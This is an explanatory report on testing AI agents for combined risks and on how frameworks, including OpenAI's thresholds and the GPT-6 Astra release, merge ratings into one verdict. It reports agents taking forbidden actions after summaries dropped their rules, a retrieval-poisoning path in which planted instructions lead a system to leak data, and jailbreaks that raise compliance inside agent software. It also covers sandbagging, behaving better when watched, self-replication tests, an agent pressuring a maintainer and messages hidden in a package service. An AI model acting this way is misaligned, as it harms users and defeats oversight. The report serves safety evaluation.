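The savings grow with the number of features. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, gives a set of 13 tests that covers every combination of settings for any three of ten on/off features. There are 120 such triples with eight combinations each, or 960 in total. Each test covers 120 of them, so at least eight tests are needed.

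Testers who use these arrays rely on the observation that most software failures involve only one or two features, and progressively fewer involve three or more. In a NASA database application, tests of single values would have triggered 67% of the failures, tests of pairs 93% and tests of triples 98%. Other programs needed tests of groups of four to six to trigger every failure. Kuhn and colleagues warn that testing only pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more. In an earlier article, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008) report a worse result for an aircraft collision-avoidance program, where testing pairs revealed only 53% of the deliberately planted faults. But larger groups require many more tests. With 20 features of five values each, covering all triples takes 444 tests and covering all groups of four takes 3,019.

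These figures come from conventional software, and AI agents may not follow the same pattern. *TestifAI* (2026), which applies related methods to deep learning, describes the rarity of larger interactions as an assumption. That assumption is especially doubtful when an attacker is looking for an unusual combination that works. Coverage also depends on how testers define the features, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out. If they record internet access only as on or off, an array can include every three-way combination and never test an agent that can post online.

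Testers also need to know what the right result would have been, because not every failure is as easy to spot as a crash. An agent that emails a customer's record to the wrong person may report that the job went well.

The biggest difference between testing a model and testing a conventional program is randomness. One run of a conventional program is often enough to show what it does in a given setting, but a model can behave well 99 times and delete a database on the hundredth. If a setting causes harm in 1% of runs, testers need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. For a severe harm, they may want evidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Testing the 13 settings in NIST's array to that standard would take 390,000 runs, and testing all 1,024 would take about 31 million.

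### Factorial tests

A covering array can find a failure, but it is not designed to measure how much a combination adds. For that, testers can use a factorial test, which runs every arrangement of the chosen features and compares the rates. Two on/off features need four settings. In this invented example, testers measure how often an agent completes a harmful task:

| | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
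|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 5% |
| Tools | 6% | 30% |

By the interaction formula, the combination adds 30 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 21 percentage points beyond the separate effects. Sampling error in all four rates affects this result, so a small test may say very little:

| Runs in each setting | Approximate 95% range for the interaction |
|---|---|
| 20 | −4 to 46 points |
| 100 | 10 to 32 points |
| 1,000 | 17 to 25 points |

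With 20 runs per setting, the testers couldn't rule out that the features' effects simply add together. Halving the width of the uncertainty range takes four times as many runs.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large factorial test from a laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent. The researchers gave five models ordinary work, such as sorting email and recovering data, in a simulated environment. They varied whether the agent could carry out an action that the rules forbade and whether it could still see those rules. An agent on a long job accumulates more text than its context can hold, so the surrounding software replaces old text with a summary. In half the runs, the summary left out the rules. The environment recorded any unauthorised change, so the researchers didn't have to trust the agent's account.

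| Runs with an unauthorised effect (300 runs per setting) | Rules visible | Rules missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action impossible | 0% | 0% |
| Forbidden action possible | 9.33% | 55% |

The interaction is 45.7 points. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 39 to 52, but the true uncertainty is larger because the 300 runs include repeated attempts by the same model at the same task.

The two zeros were certain in advance because an agent can't carry out an action that the environment doesn't offer, so the interaction equals the effect of hiding the rules when a forbidden action is possible. It still matters because many real permissions work the same way. For example, a missing rule about the customer database does no harm until someone gives the agent access to it.

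The averages also combine tasks with very different results. The published breakdown implies that all 28 violations with the rules visible came from one task, recovering missing research material. In that task, agents broke the rules in 56% of runs when they could see them and in every run when they couldn't. In the other five tasks, the rates were 0% and 46%. The interaction is about the same size in both groups, but keeping the rules visible would be enough protection only in the group of five.

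Ying and colleagues then tried ten new urgent tasks, each with a forbidden action available. Agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs when the summary omitted the rules, and in none of 250 runs when the rules remained. On four of these tasks, the researchers also tried a summary that kept the rules and saw no violations in 100 runs, so summarising alone did not cause the violations. They recommend storing rules separately from the history that the software summarises.

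The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so 55% is not the rate at which ordinary summaries cause trouble. That rate depends on how often real summaries drop a rule. But at 3 a.m. on the overnight shift, the firm's instruction to leave the customer database alone could disappear from the assistant's context while the key kept working. A short daytime test would miss this because it would end before the software made a summary.

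### Testing parts and testing the whole

It takes less work to test each skill separately and infer what the system could do with all of them. AISI has done this for self-replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers. Models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that success in these controlled tests doesn't mean a model could replicate itself in real conditions.

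Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines, including its weights and the software it runs in, without human supervision. Most of the models tested in mid-2025 stayed in the lowest of three risk zones, while several reasoning models reached the middle one. A model can score high on the component steps and still score low on the full task, since one weak step can stop the rest.

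AISI's simulated company network tests a whole 32-step attack, which ends with the theft of data from a protected database. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version finished it in six of ten. The agent reaches the data only at the end, so averaging 16 steps doesn't amount to half the risk of a complete attack. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an agent with a 95% chance of success at each step would finish only 19% of the time, while one with a 97.9% chance would finish half the time. An improvement too small to stand out in component tests can therefore greatly increase the chance of a complete attack.

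Ten attempts are too few to show how much the later version improved. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least as large as three successes against six would still appear about 37% of the time. The result does show that both versions can finish the attack under these conditions, since one success is enough to show that.

Component tests can also make a system look safer than it is. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares how often models comply with harmful requests on their own and inside agent software built for scientific work. Given the same direct requests, GPT-5.2 complied with 2% on its own, 20% inside ChemToolAgent, 24% inside Biomni and 72% inside DrugAgent. Under an automated attack called PAIR, GPT-5.5's compliance rose from 2% on its own to between 38% and 60% inside the agents. But some agents made little difference, and one, CACTUS, reduced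 compliance by 20 points in one comparison. Because the effect varies so much between agents, a buyer can't estimate a system's safety from the model's own refusal rate plus a safety margin.

A whole-system test can show that a combination fails without showing why. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* describes a 2026 experiment in which a model received the same prompts and safety policies with and without working tools, so that a difference in behaviour points to the tools. The experiment covered only one task, transferring funds, and when the model had no working tools, the researchers could judge only what it wrote. Component tests are most useful for this kind of diagnosis, after a whole-system test has found a problem.

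### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

For some harms, the whole system includes a person and a workplace. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a system, the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and the researchers gave 77 participants, chosen at random, access to frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off.

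Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The researchers had picked models that scored well on biology benchmarks, but participants still had to choose the right materials from an inventory and keep living cells free of contamination. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks.

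The trial does not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with no benefit, though a modest one seems more likely.

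The trial used mid-2025 models, and a trial with newer ones could produce different results. It also supplied the laboratory and materials, so it left out some obstacles. The researchers found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture, but nearly all the participants were close to the bottom of the experience scale, so the trial cannot show what an expert would gain.

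### Choosing the combinations that matter

Testing every setting with hundreds of runs, let alone an eight-week trial, is impractical. Safety engineers use hazard analysis to narrow down which settings to test. They start from the losses they want to prevent and work out which conditions could lead to them.

Traditional methods such as fault trees trace an accident to a part that failed. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, explain that these methods can miss accidents in which every part works as designed. They tried three alternatives on a generic coding agent inside an AI company. One of these, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, goes through these steps:

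1. List the losses to prevent, such as stolen data or losing control of the company's code.
2. Identify the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
3. Map who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives.
4. Look for control actions that would be unsafe, and work out how they could come about.

One hazard they found was a mismatch between the safeguards and the model's actual capability or autonomy, which a reviewer could miss by looking at either alone. They also questioned whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough for an agent that acts quickly. Another concern was that reviewers judge each code change separately, without checking whether the changes together weaken security.

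The software firm could use the same reasoning. It wants to prevent the theft of customer records, and its main control on overnight work is a programmer who reads the logs the next morning. That control comes too late if the assistant has a database key and internet access. So the firm should test the key, internet access and overnight work together, with as many runs as is practical. It could then use a covering array, with fewer runs per setting, to look for interactions nobody thought of.

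The firm can also draw tests from past incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure. What users could see, stop and undo depended on the agent's setup as well as the model. All 12 kinds occurred at both autonomy levels in the study, so requiring more approvals may limit the damage without preventing the failure. The firm could directly test what users can see, stop and undo, including whether a programmer at home can stop the assistant at 3 a.m. and restore what it deleted.

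Hazard analysis depends heavily on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably produce different lists of hazards from the same sources. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are supposed to make the judgements visible so that others can check them. For an important system, it would make sense for two teams to identify hazards separately and then compare their lists. Carlucci and colleagues also worked from public documents about a generic developer, so their findings show what the method can reveal but are not an assessment of any particular company.

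### When to test again

A test result applies to the setting the testers used. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require regular evaluations, plus a reassessment after any material change in a model's performance. That trigger is too narrow for combined risk, because new access permissions can make a system dangerous even if the model hasn't changed.

A new model is still the clearest reason to test again. *AgentAssay* (2026), which proposes ways to test agents for new faults, warns that an agent tested with one model may fail badly with another because the models call tools or format their answers differently. The experiments above suggest several other triggers:

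| Change | Why the old result may not apply |
|---|---|
| Different model or model version | Every earlier result depended on the old model |
| New harness | The same model may comply with more harmful requests |
| New way of summarising long sessions | A summary may drop the rules |
| New tool, or wider permissions on an existing key | The agent can take actions that the tests didn't include |
| Longer shifts or fewer approvals | A mistake can continue for longer before anyone notices |
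| Weaker or missing safeguard | Another feature may have depended on it |

The firm does not have to start again after every change. If it alters one of ten features, it can concentrate on the nine of 45 pairs and 36 of 120 triples that include that feature. Adding an eleventh feature creates ten new pairs and 45 new triples. Replacing the model affects every pair and triple.

The firm may not know about some changes, such as an update to a hosted model, so it is useful to test on a fixed schedule even when nothing seems to have changed. The firm should compare each new result with the one from the original approval and with the previous one.

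### What a clean result can miss

A model may fail a dangerous task only because the testers gave it poor prompts, unsuitable tools or too little time. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), each run of AISI's network attack could use up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Testers who set a lower limit might stop an agent that would have finished. At that 100-million-token limit, 300 runs of each of NIST's 13 settings would take up to 390 billion tokens, so testers often have to choose between testing more settings and testing a few properly. For open models, they also have to consider what capabilities an attacker could add by fine-tuning the weights.

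A model might also recognise a test and behave differently. Shanghai AI Lab tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. A model could also follow rules more carefully when it suspects someone is watching. This can distort the measured interaction as well as the individual rates. If an agent suspects a test only when it has powerful tools and no safeguards, it may behave unusually well in that setting, and the test will underestimate the interaction. More runs won't correct this, because the agent may recognise the test every time.

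Tests can't cover tools that nobody has connected yet, or ones the testers don't recognise as tools, such as the package service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on prompts, connected tools and other software. It adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems. The firm can reduce this problem by blocking every tool and connection it hasn't tested, although an agent may still use the permitted ones in ways the testers didn't anticipate.

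## How do risk frameworks turn separate ratings into one verdict?

Tests give the software firm separate findings about its coding assistant, but its managers need one answer about whether the assistant may work overnight. Different methods of reaching that answer can produce opposite verdicts. Many frameworks rate each feature on a short scale, then combine the ratings by taking the highest, adding them, multiplying them, or counting how many exceed a limit. Alternatively, a reviewer can judge the system as a whole, or model how its features could lead to harm and estimate the probability.

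### Four formulas applied to three systems

Suppose the firm rates three assistants from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on capability, autonomy and access (the tools and data they can reach). X is a competent model that works for an hour at a time and can read some company files, so it rates 2 on all three. Y is the best model available, but it only answers questions in a chat window. Z is a weak model that works all night and has the database key.

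| Rule | X (2,2,2) | Y (3,1,1) | Z (1,3,3) | Order, riskiest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest rating | 2 | 3 | 3 | Y and Z tie, then X |
| Sum | 6 | 5 | 7 | Z, X, Y |
| Product | 8 | 3 | 9 | Z, X, Y |
| Number of ratings of 2 or more | 3 | 1 | 2 | X, Z, Y |

The highest-rating rule ranks Y above X, but the other three rank X higher. The counting rule's result also depends on its limit. If the firm counted only ratings of 3, X would score 0 and fall to last place.

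The right order depends on the harm. If the managers fear that someone will use an assistant to plan a difficult crime, Y may be the most dangerous, because a person can carry out its advice. If they fear losing the customer database, the obvious concern is Z, not Y, because Y can't access the database.

Each rule also assumes something about how the factors interact. The formula given earlier shows this when autonomy and access rise from 1 to 3, first separately and then together, while capability stays at 1.

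| Rule | Interaction between autonomy and access |
|---|---|
| Highest rating | 3 − 3 − 3 + 1 = −2 |
| Sum | 7 − 5 − 5 + 3 = 0 |
| Product | 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Number of ratings of 2 or more | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |

The highest-rating rule treats the features as if they overlapped, because once one of them reaches 3, the others can't make the score worse. The rule's advantages are that mild ratings can't dilute a severe one and that everyone can see which feature to fix.

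Adding the ratings treats each feature's risk as independent of the others. This is reasonable for unrelated harms, and the total falls whenever the firm reduces any rating. But the sum leaves out any extra risk the features create in combination.

Multiplying ratings assumes that features compound, like steps in a chain that must all succeed for harm to occur. If any step is missing, the chance of harm is zero. But ratings on a scale that starts at 1 can't multiply to zero, so an assistant with no access to anything would still get a positive score.

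Some frameworks, such as Meta's Rule of Two, count features and apply a limit to the total. The features interact only at that limit, where one more changes the verdict. People can apply such a rule quickly because each feature is a yes-or-no question, but a feature that barely qualifies counts as much as an extreme one.

### What the numbers mean

Ratings like these are ordinal, which means they rank the levels but don't measure how far apart they are. A 2 might be twice as dangerous as a 1, or a hundred times as dangerous, so statisticians object to multiplying them. If the firm relabelled low, medium and high as 0, 1 and 2, the products would be 1 for X and 0 for both Y and Z, and X would move from second place to first even though the order of the levels hadn't changed.

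Adding has a similar problem. If the levels are labelled 1, 2 and 5, the sums are 6 for X, 7 for Y and 11 for Z, so Y moves above X. The highest-rating and counting rules give the same order whatever the labels, as long as higher levels get higher numbers. But both rules still require a 3 for autonomy to be roughly as serious as a 3 for access.

Multiplying ratings can be defended if someone defines what the numbers mean. Suppose each level stands for ten times the danger of the one below, so that ratings of 1, 2 and 3 mean 1, 10 and 100. The products are then 1,000 for X, 100 for Y and 10,000 for Z. Adding the original ratings gives the same order, because each extra point in the sum multiplies the product by ten. A framework that adds its ratings may therefore already be based on compounding, and a reader can't tell without knowing how it defines the levels.

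### The Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model

The access scheme that Toh and Jain proposed in September 2026 uses the highest-rating rule to decide who may have a model. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone can use its models anonymously. Tier 2 is for research and development, with registration and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 is for frontier systems, which only vetted organisations can use, and nobody can download the weights. Four axes determine the tier:

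- **Capability:** assessors look at training compute, benchmark scores and dangerous-capability evaluations, with the evaluations dominating the boundary between Tiers 2 and 3.
- **Autonomy:** a five-level scale runs from answering prompts to acquiring resources or starting other agents.
- **Domain consequence:** a system for critical infrastructure, finance or biological design needs a higher tier than an equally capable general one.
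- **Usage and safety:** this covers the system's declared purpose and the evidence that its safeguards work.

The system's tier, T, is the highest that any axis indicates:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_usage)

A developer therefore can't get a frontier model into Tier 1 by calling it educational. But a model at Tier 2 on capability, autonomy and domain, and Tier 1 on usage, gets the same tier as one at Tier 2 on capability alone. Even four middling ratings don't produce a higher tier than one does. This fits badly with Toh and Jain's view that autonomy multiplies the consequences of misuse or malfunction. If autonomy has that effect, a regulator should worry more about a model with middling capability and middling autonomy than about one with middling capability and low autonomy.

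Their alternative formula can account for this. It sets the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone can download the model anonymously), and leaves the tier unchanged. For each breadth, the regulator estimates the expected harm, given that wider access means weaker control over users. The permitted breadth is the widest that keeps expected harm within a fixed tolerance.

Toh and Jain don't specify how to calculate expected harm, and the result depends heavily on the method used. In the invented example below, the tolerance is 4 and harm is proportional to breadth. The ratings for capability, autonomy and domain stand for real quantities.

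| Expected harm | Permitted breadth for (2,1,1) | Permitted breadth for (2,2,2) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rating × breadth | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of ratings × breadth | 1 | 0.67 |
| Product of ratings × breadth | 1 | 0.5 |

Both models are in Tier 2, but two of the three calculations restrict the one with three middling ratings. Even simple addition restricts it, because the total can exceed the tolerance without any compounding. Toh and Jain define only the two ends of the breadth scale, so a regulator would also have to decide what 0.5 means in practice.

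The tier rule's advantage is that a regulator can use it without estimating expected harm. The access formula requires that estimate, but its result is closer to what the regulator wants to know.

### Following one path to harm

Probabilistic risk assessment can produce such an estimate by breaking an accident into a chain of events and estimating the probability of each. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance that a series of failures will damage a reactor core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies it to general-purpose AI systems.

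Assessors ask what harm each of a system's capabilities, areas of specialist knowledge and affordances could lead to. They also work backwards from possible harms. One of the paths in the paper begins with a system that can add outside documents to the store of information it consults. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the system stores it. Later, while answering an ordinary question, the system retrieves the document and follows the instructions, perhaps by forwarding sensitive data to someone who shouldn't have it. This attack is similar to the theft from Email-Bot's inbox but takes longer.

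Wisakanto and colleagues describe this path without numbers, so the ones here are invented:

| Event, given that the earlier ones have happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| An attacker plants a document this year | 0.2 |
| The system stores it | 0.5 |
| The system retrieves it and follows the instructions | 0.3 |
| The data reaches the attacker | 0.5 |

Multiplying these gives 0.015, or 1.5% a year. Multiplying them is valid because they are probabilities, not ratings. The steps don't have to be independent, since each probability is conditional on the earlier events having happened.

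The assessors then place the probability and the loss in broad bands. A probability of 1.5% falls in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. A loss of $20 million falls in the lowest of six severity bands, which starts at $10 million or one death. The assessors use a table to convert this pair into a risk level of 4, on a scale from 0 to 9. If the firm blocked most outbound connections, reducing the last probability to 0.05, the overall probability would fall to 0.15% and the risk level to 3.

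Evidence for the probabilities can come from tests, incident records, theory or expert judgement. In one of the paper's examples, a red team (people hired to attack a system) gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. The assessor considers how closely the test resembles the scenario, then records the 30% as partial evidence for one step. For other steps, such as whether an attacker will bother to plant a document, the assessor may have little evidence except judgement.

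*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also uses language models as estimators and compares their estimates with those of human experts. It models the risk without AI and then estimates the risk with AI; the difference is the marginal risk. Using language models could greatly reduce the work of filling in a large risk model, but their estimates could match the experts' and still be wrong.

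### Interactions and guesses

In probabilistic risk assessment, assessors can estimate the risk of a combination directly, so they don't need a general formula for how risks compound. In the version by Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors check whether two features together would open a new path to harm or worsen an existing one. If so, they give the combination its own scenario. There are too many larger groups of features to check, so for these they rely on threats that people already know about or can imagine. An assessor could therefore miss a danger like the lethal trifecta, which needs three features, if they had never heard of it.

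Checking pairs is also optional. Six of the method's eleven versions leave it out, although the one recommended for ordinary assessments includes it.

The final report gives the highest risk level found in any scenario, so that averaging can't hide the worst one. Applying the highest-rating rule to scenarios works better than applying it to separate features, because a dangerous combination of features can have a high rating of its own. But ten scenarios at level 5 produce the same overall rating as one, although a separate table shows how many there are. A team that writes more scenarios will also tend to find a higher maximum, so a careful assessment may make a system look worse than a hasty one would.

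The most common criticism is that the probabilities may be guesses. If each of the example's four probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the total could range from about 0.09% to 24%, and the risk level from 2 to 4. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that estimates for unprecedented events will be imprecise and may not be perfectly reproducible. In their comparison of assessment methods, they give their own method a low mark for enforcing objectivity.

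The argument for this approach is that assessors have to write down their assumptions, so others can challenge a particular step instead of arguing about a general impression. Wide bands also avoid claiming more precision than the evidence allows. Some conclusions hold even if most of the numbers are wrong. For example, cutting the last probability from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the total risk tenfold whatever the other three are. But the work takes a lot of time and expertise, and the published tool was a spreadsheet still in initial user testing.

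Mapping the path to harm can be useful even without probabilities. Chin draws causal maps of six catastrophic risks but doesn't estimate how likely or severe they are. For a biological attack, his map shows that safeguards could limit the tools for designing a pathogen or, much later, reduce the damage from a pandemic. The map can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Where risk matrices go wrong

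A risk matrix, a standard tool in many industries, is a table that turns likelihood and severity into a risk level. Its main weakness is that it can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example with two fuel leaks, taken from earlier work by Cox and colleagues. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a military safety standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the small spills would count as negligible and the large one as more severe. The matrix therefore rates the weekly spill high and the small spills medium, even though the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel.

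The matrix for AI can produce the same error. If only financial damage is considered, a scenario with a 90% chance of costing $190 million gets a risk level of 4. A scenario with a 1.1% chance of costing $210 million, which is just inside the next severity band, gets a 5. The first scenario's expected loss is $171 million, about 74 times the second's.

Risk matrices misrank hazards most badly when likely harms tend to be mild and severe harms rare. Imagine a matrix that scores probability and severity from 0 to 1, and rates a hazard low if neither score exceeds 0.5 and medium if one does. If the two scores always add up to 0.75, every low hazard has a greater expected harm (probability × severity) than every medium hazard. For example, a low hazard might have an expected harm of 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14, and a medium hazard only 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.065. AI agents may well follow this pattern, making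 small mistakes every day and causing disasters very rarely.

Matrices do better when likelihood and severity rise together, and Wolters Kluwer, an information company, quotes Cox as saying they can then be very useful. An organisation may also reasonably rank a rare disaster above frequent small losses of the same total size, because it could survive the small losses. But that wouldn't justify treating $210 million so differently from $190 million. Keeping the original estimates beside the risk level would let managers catch mistakes like this one.

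### Overall judgement

Instead of using a formula, a reviewer can judge the system as a whole, as the open-weight framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai recommends for its four dimensions. This avoids any fixed assumption about how the ratings interact. A reviewer looking at Z might notice that its key opens the backups as well as the database, which would make a mistake much harder to undo. None of the four formulas would account for this unless someone had included it in the access rating.

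Overall judgements are hard to reproduce, but the team procedure in probabilistic risk assessment partly helps. Assessors make their estimates separately, then compare their reasons wherever the estimates differ widely. They don't have to agree, but the final assessment records the highest estimate left after discussion. A firm could also give the same ten systems to two reviewers and see how often their verdicts differ.

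Formulas are less reproducible than they look, because people still have to choose the ratings. If one reviewer rates Z's capability 1 and another rates it 2, the product doubles from 9 to 18.

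## How do AI companies decide who gets which capabilities?

AI companies generally use capability thresholds to decide how to release a model, rather than adding up ratings. Their safety frameworks set thresholds in separate dangerous fields, such as biology and hacking, and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. Those safeguards largely determine who can use the model, and for what. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies published such documents after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

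METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what AI companies' safety policies have in common. The companies say when they will test a model and that they will try not to underestimate its capabilities. They also commit to halting development if a dangerous capability appears before they can put the right safeguards in place. METR notes that the policies still differ from one another.

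### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers risks of "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each field has two thresholds, High for models that could significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for models that could create a new kind of danger. In biology, for example, a model is High if it helps novices create known threats, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

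Reaching High triggers a case-by-case review, after which OpenAI can still release the model. Its Safety Advisory Group considers whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees their decisions. Critical is closer to a bright line, because under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

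### Do the thresholds name combinations?

OpenAI rates each field separately, so a model just below High in both biology and hacking doesn't count as High in either. But parts of the framework do mention features in combination:

| Provision | Wording | Features combined |
|---|---|---|
| Critical threshold, biology and chemistry | A model "connected to tools and equipment" can make a threat "without human intervention" | Skill, tools, autonomy |
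| Critical threshold, cybersecurity | "A tool-augmented model" can find and exploit unknown flaws "without human intervention" | Skill, tools, autonomy |
| Explanation of the High cybersecurity risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that bypasses safeguards could undermine OpenAI's control of other risks | Hacking, autonomy, weakened safeguards |
| Response to Long-range Autonomy | Required "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories" | Autonomy, and skill in any tracked field |

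The two Critical thresholds describe what a model could do if someone equipped it. They don't depend on what a particular customer has connected to the model, so the database key would not change the rating of the software firm's assistant. The third provision only explains why hacking ability matters.

The fourth is a rule about a combination of capabilities. If a model has both long-range autonomy and High or Critical skill in a tracked field, OpenAI requires a report on its safeguards against misalignment. Long-range autonomy means being able to carry out something like a whole cyberattack without human direction, including deceiving people where necessary. The Mythos 5 agent that pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code combined hacking with social pressure in this way. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company otherwise handles persuasion outside the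 framework.

OpenAI's separate category for models that could survive, copy themselves and cause severe harm also leaves out combinations. It covers only models that could do all this without any of the tracked capabilities, so it would exclude a model that needed some hacking skill to spread. The cybersecurity threshold might not cover that model either, if its hacking skill was below High but good enough for it to copy itself.

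None of the six thresholds mentions open weights. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it accounted for openness by testing a deliberately modified version against the ordinary High threshold. This worked because the testers thought about what an attacker could change, which the threshold did not require them to do.

The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that cybersecurity is the only field in which a threshold triggers safeguards against misalignment. The rule on long-range autonomy partly addresses this because it covers every tracked field, but it requires only a report. The essay also complains that OpenAI doesn't say how confident it must be that its safeguards work, which makes the whole framework a weak commitment.

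After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI adopted more explicit rules about combinations of capabilities and access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's monitoring had focused on work that could combine advanced capabilities with tools, sensitive systems and networks, but had not covered every training run that used tools. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which gives it a reason not to monitor everything.

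In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company checks at each stage whether its combined protections are sufficient for "the model's capabilities and access". This is very close to a test of combined risk, although the wording leaves the judgement to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had begun revising its framework in August.

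AI companies commonly judge each field separately. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks tend to focus on predefined categories, such as weapons of mass destruction and hacking, and don't define ways to detect new threats. It could easily be nobody's job to find a danger that arises between two categories.

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating, its first at that level, in *Path to Astra*.

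Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than Sol on this test and also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary account full control.

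OpenAI's response was milder than the framework's phrase "halt further development" suggests. The company paused Astra work that did not meet its new controls and continued smaller runs that did. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and four days later declared the safeguards sufficient for release. Its posts describe many of these controls but give no measurable standard that an outsider could have used to judge when development could resume.

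The Critical rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access, but most users get a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so about a fifth as many got through with Astra. If Astra's help were more than five times as useful to an attacker as Sol's, this improvement would not by itself offset the extra capability. OpenAI also uses classifiers outside the model and applies broader refusals to accounts it considers higher-risk.

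A second set of monitors checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its authority. These monitors matter because a model that refuses a criminal's request can still misbehave during a legitimate task, as AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks showed. When a monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action. A task running through the API, which connects the model directly to a customer's software, stops without that option.

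OpenAI expects false alarms, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that they can affect long-running tasks and work unrelated to security. If the software firm used Astra through the API overnight, programmers might arrive to find that the assistant had stopped at midnight over a harmless command, which would be annoying but much easier to fix than a deleted database.

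### Who qualifies for fuller access

OpenAI first offered Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to approved defenders through Daybreak, its trusted-access programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models with fewer restrictions, for work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity to teams whose authorised work includes developing exploits or simulating attacks.

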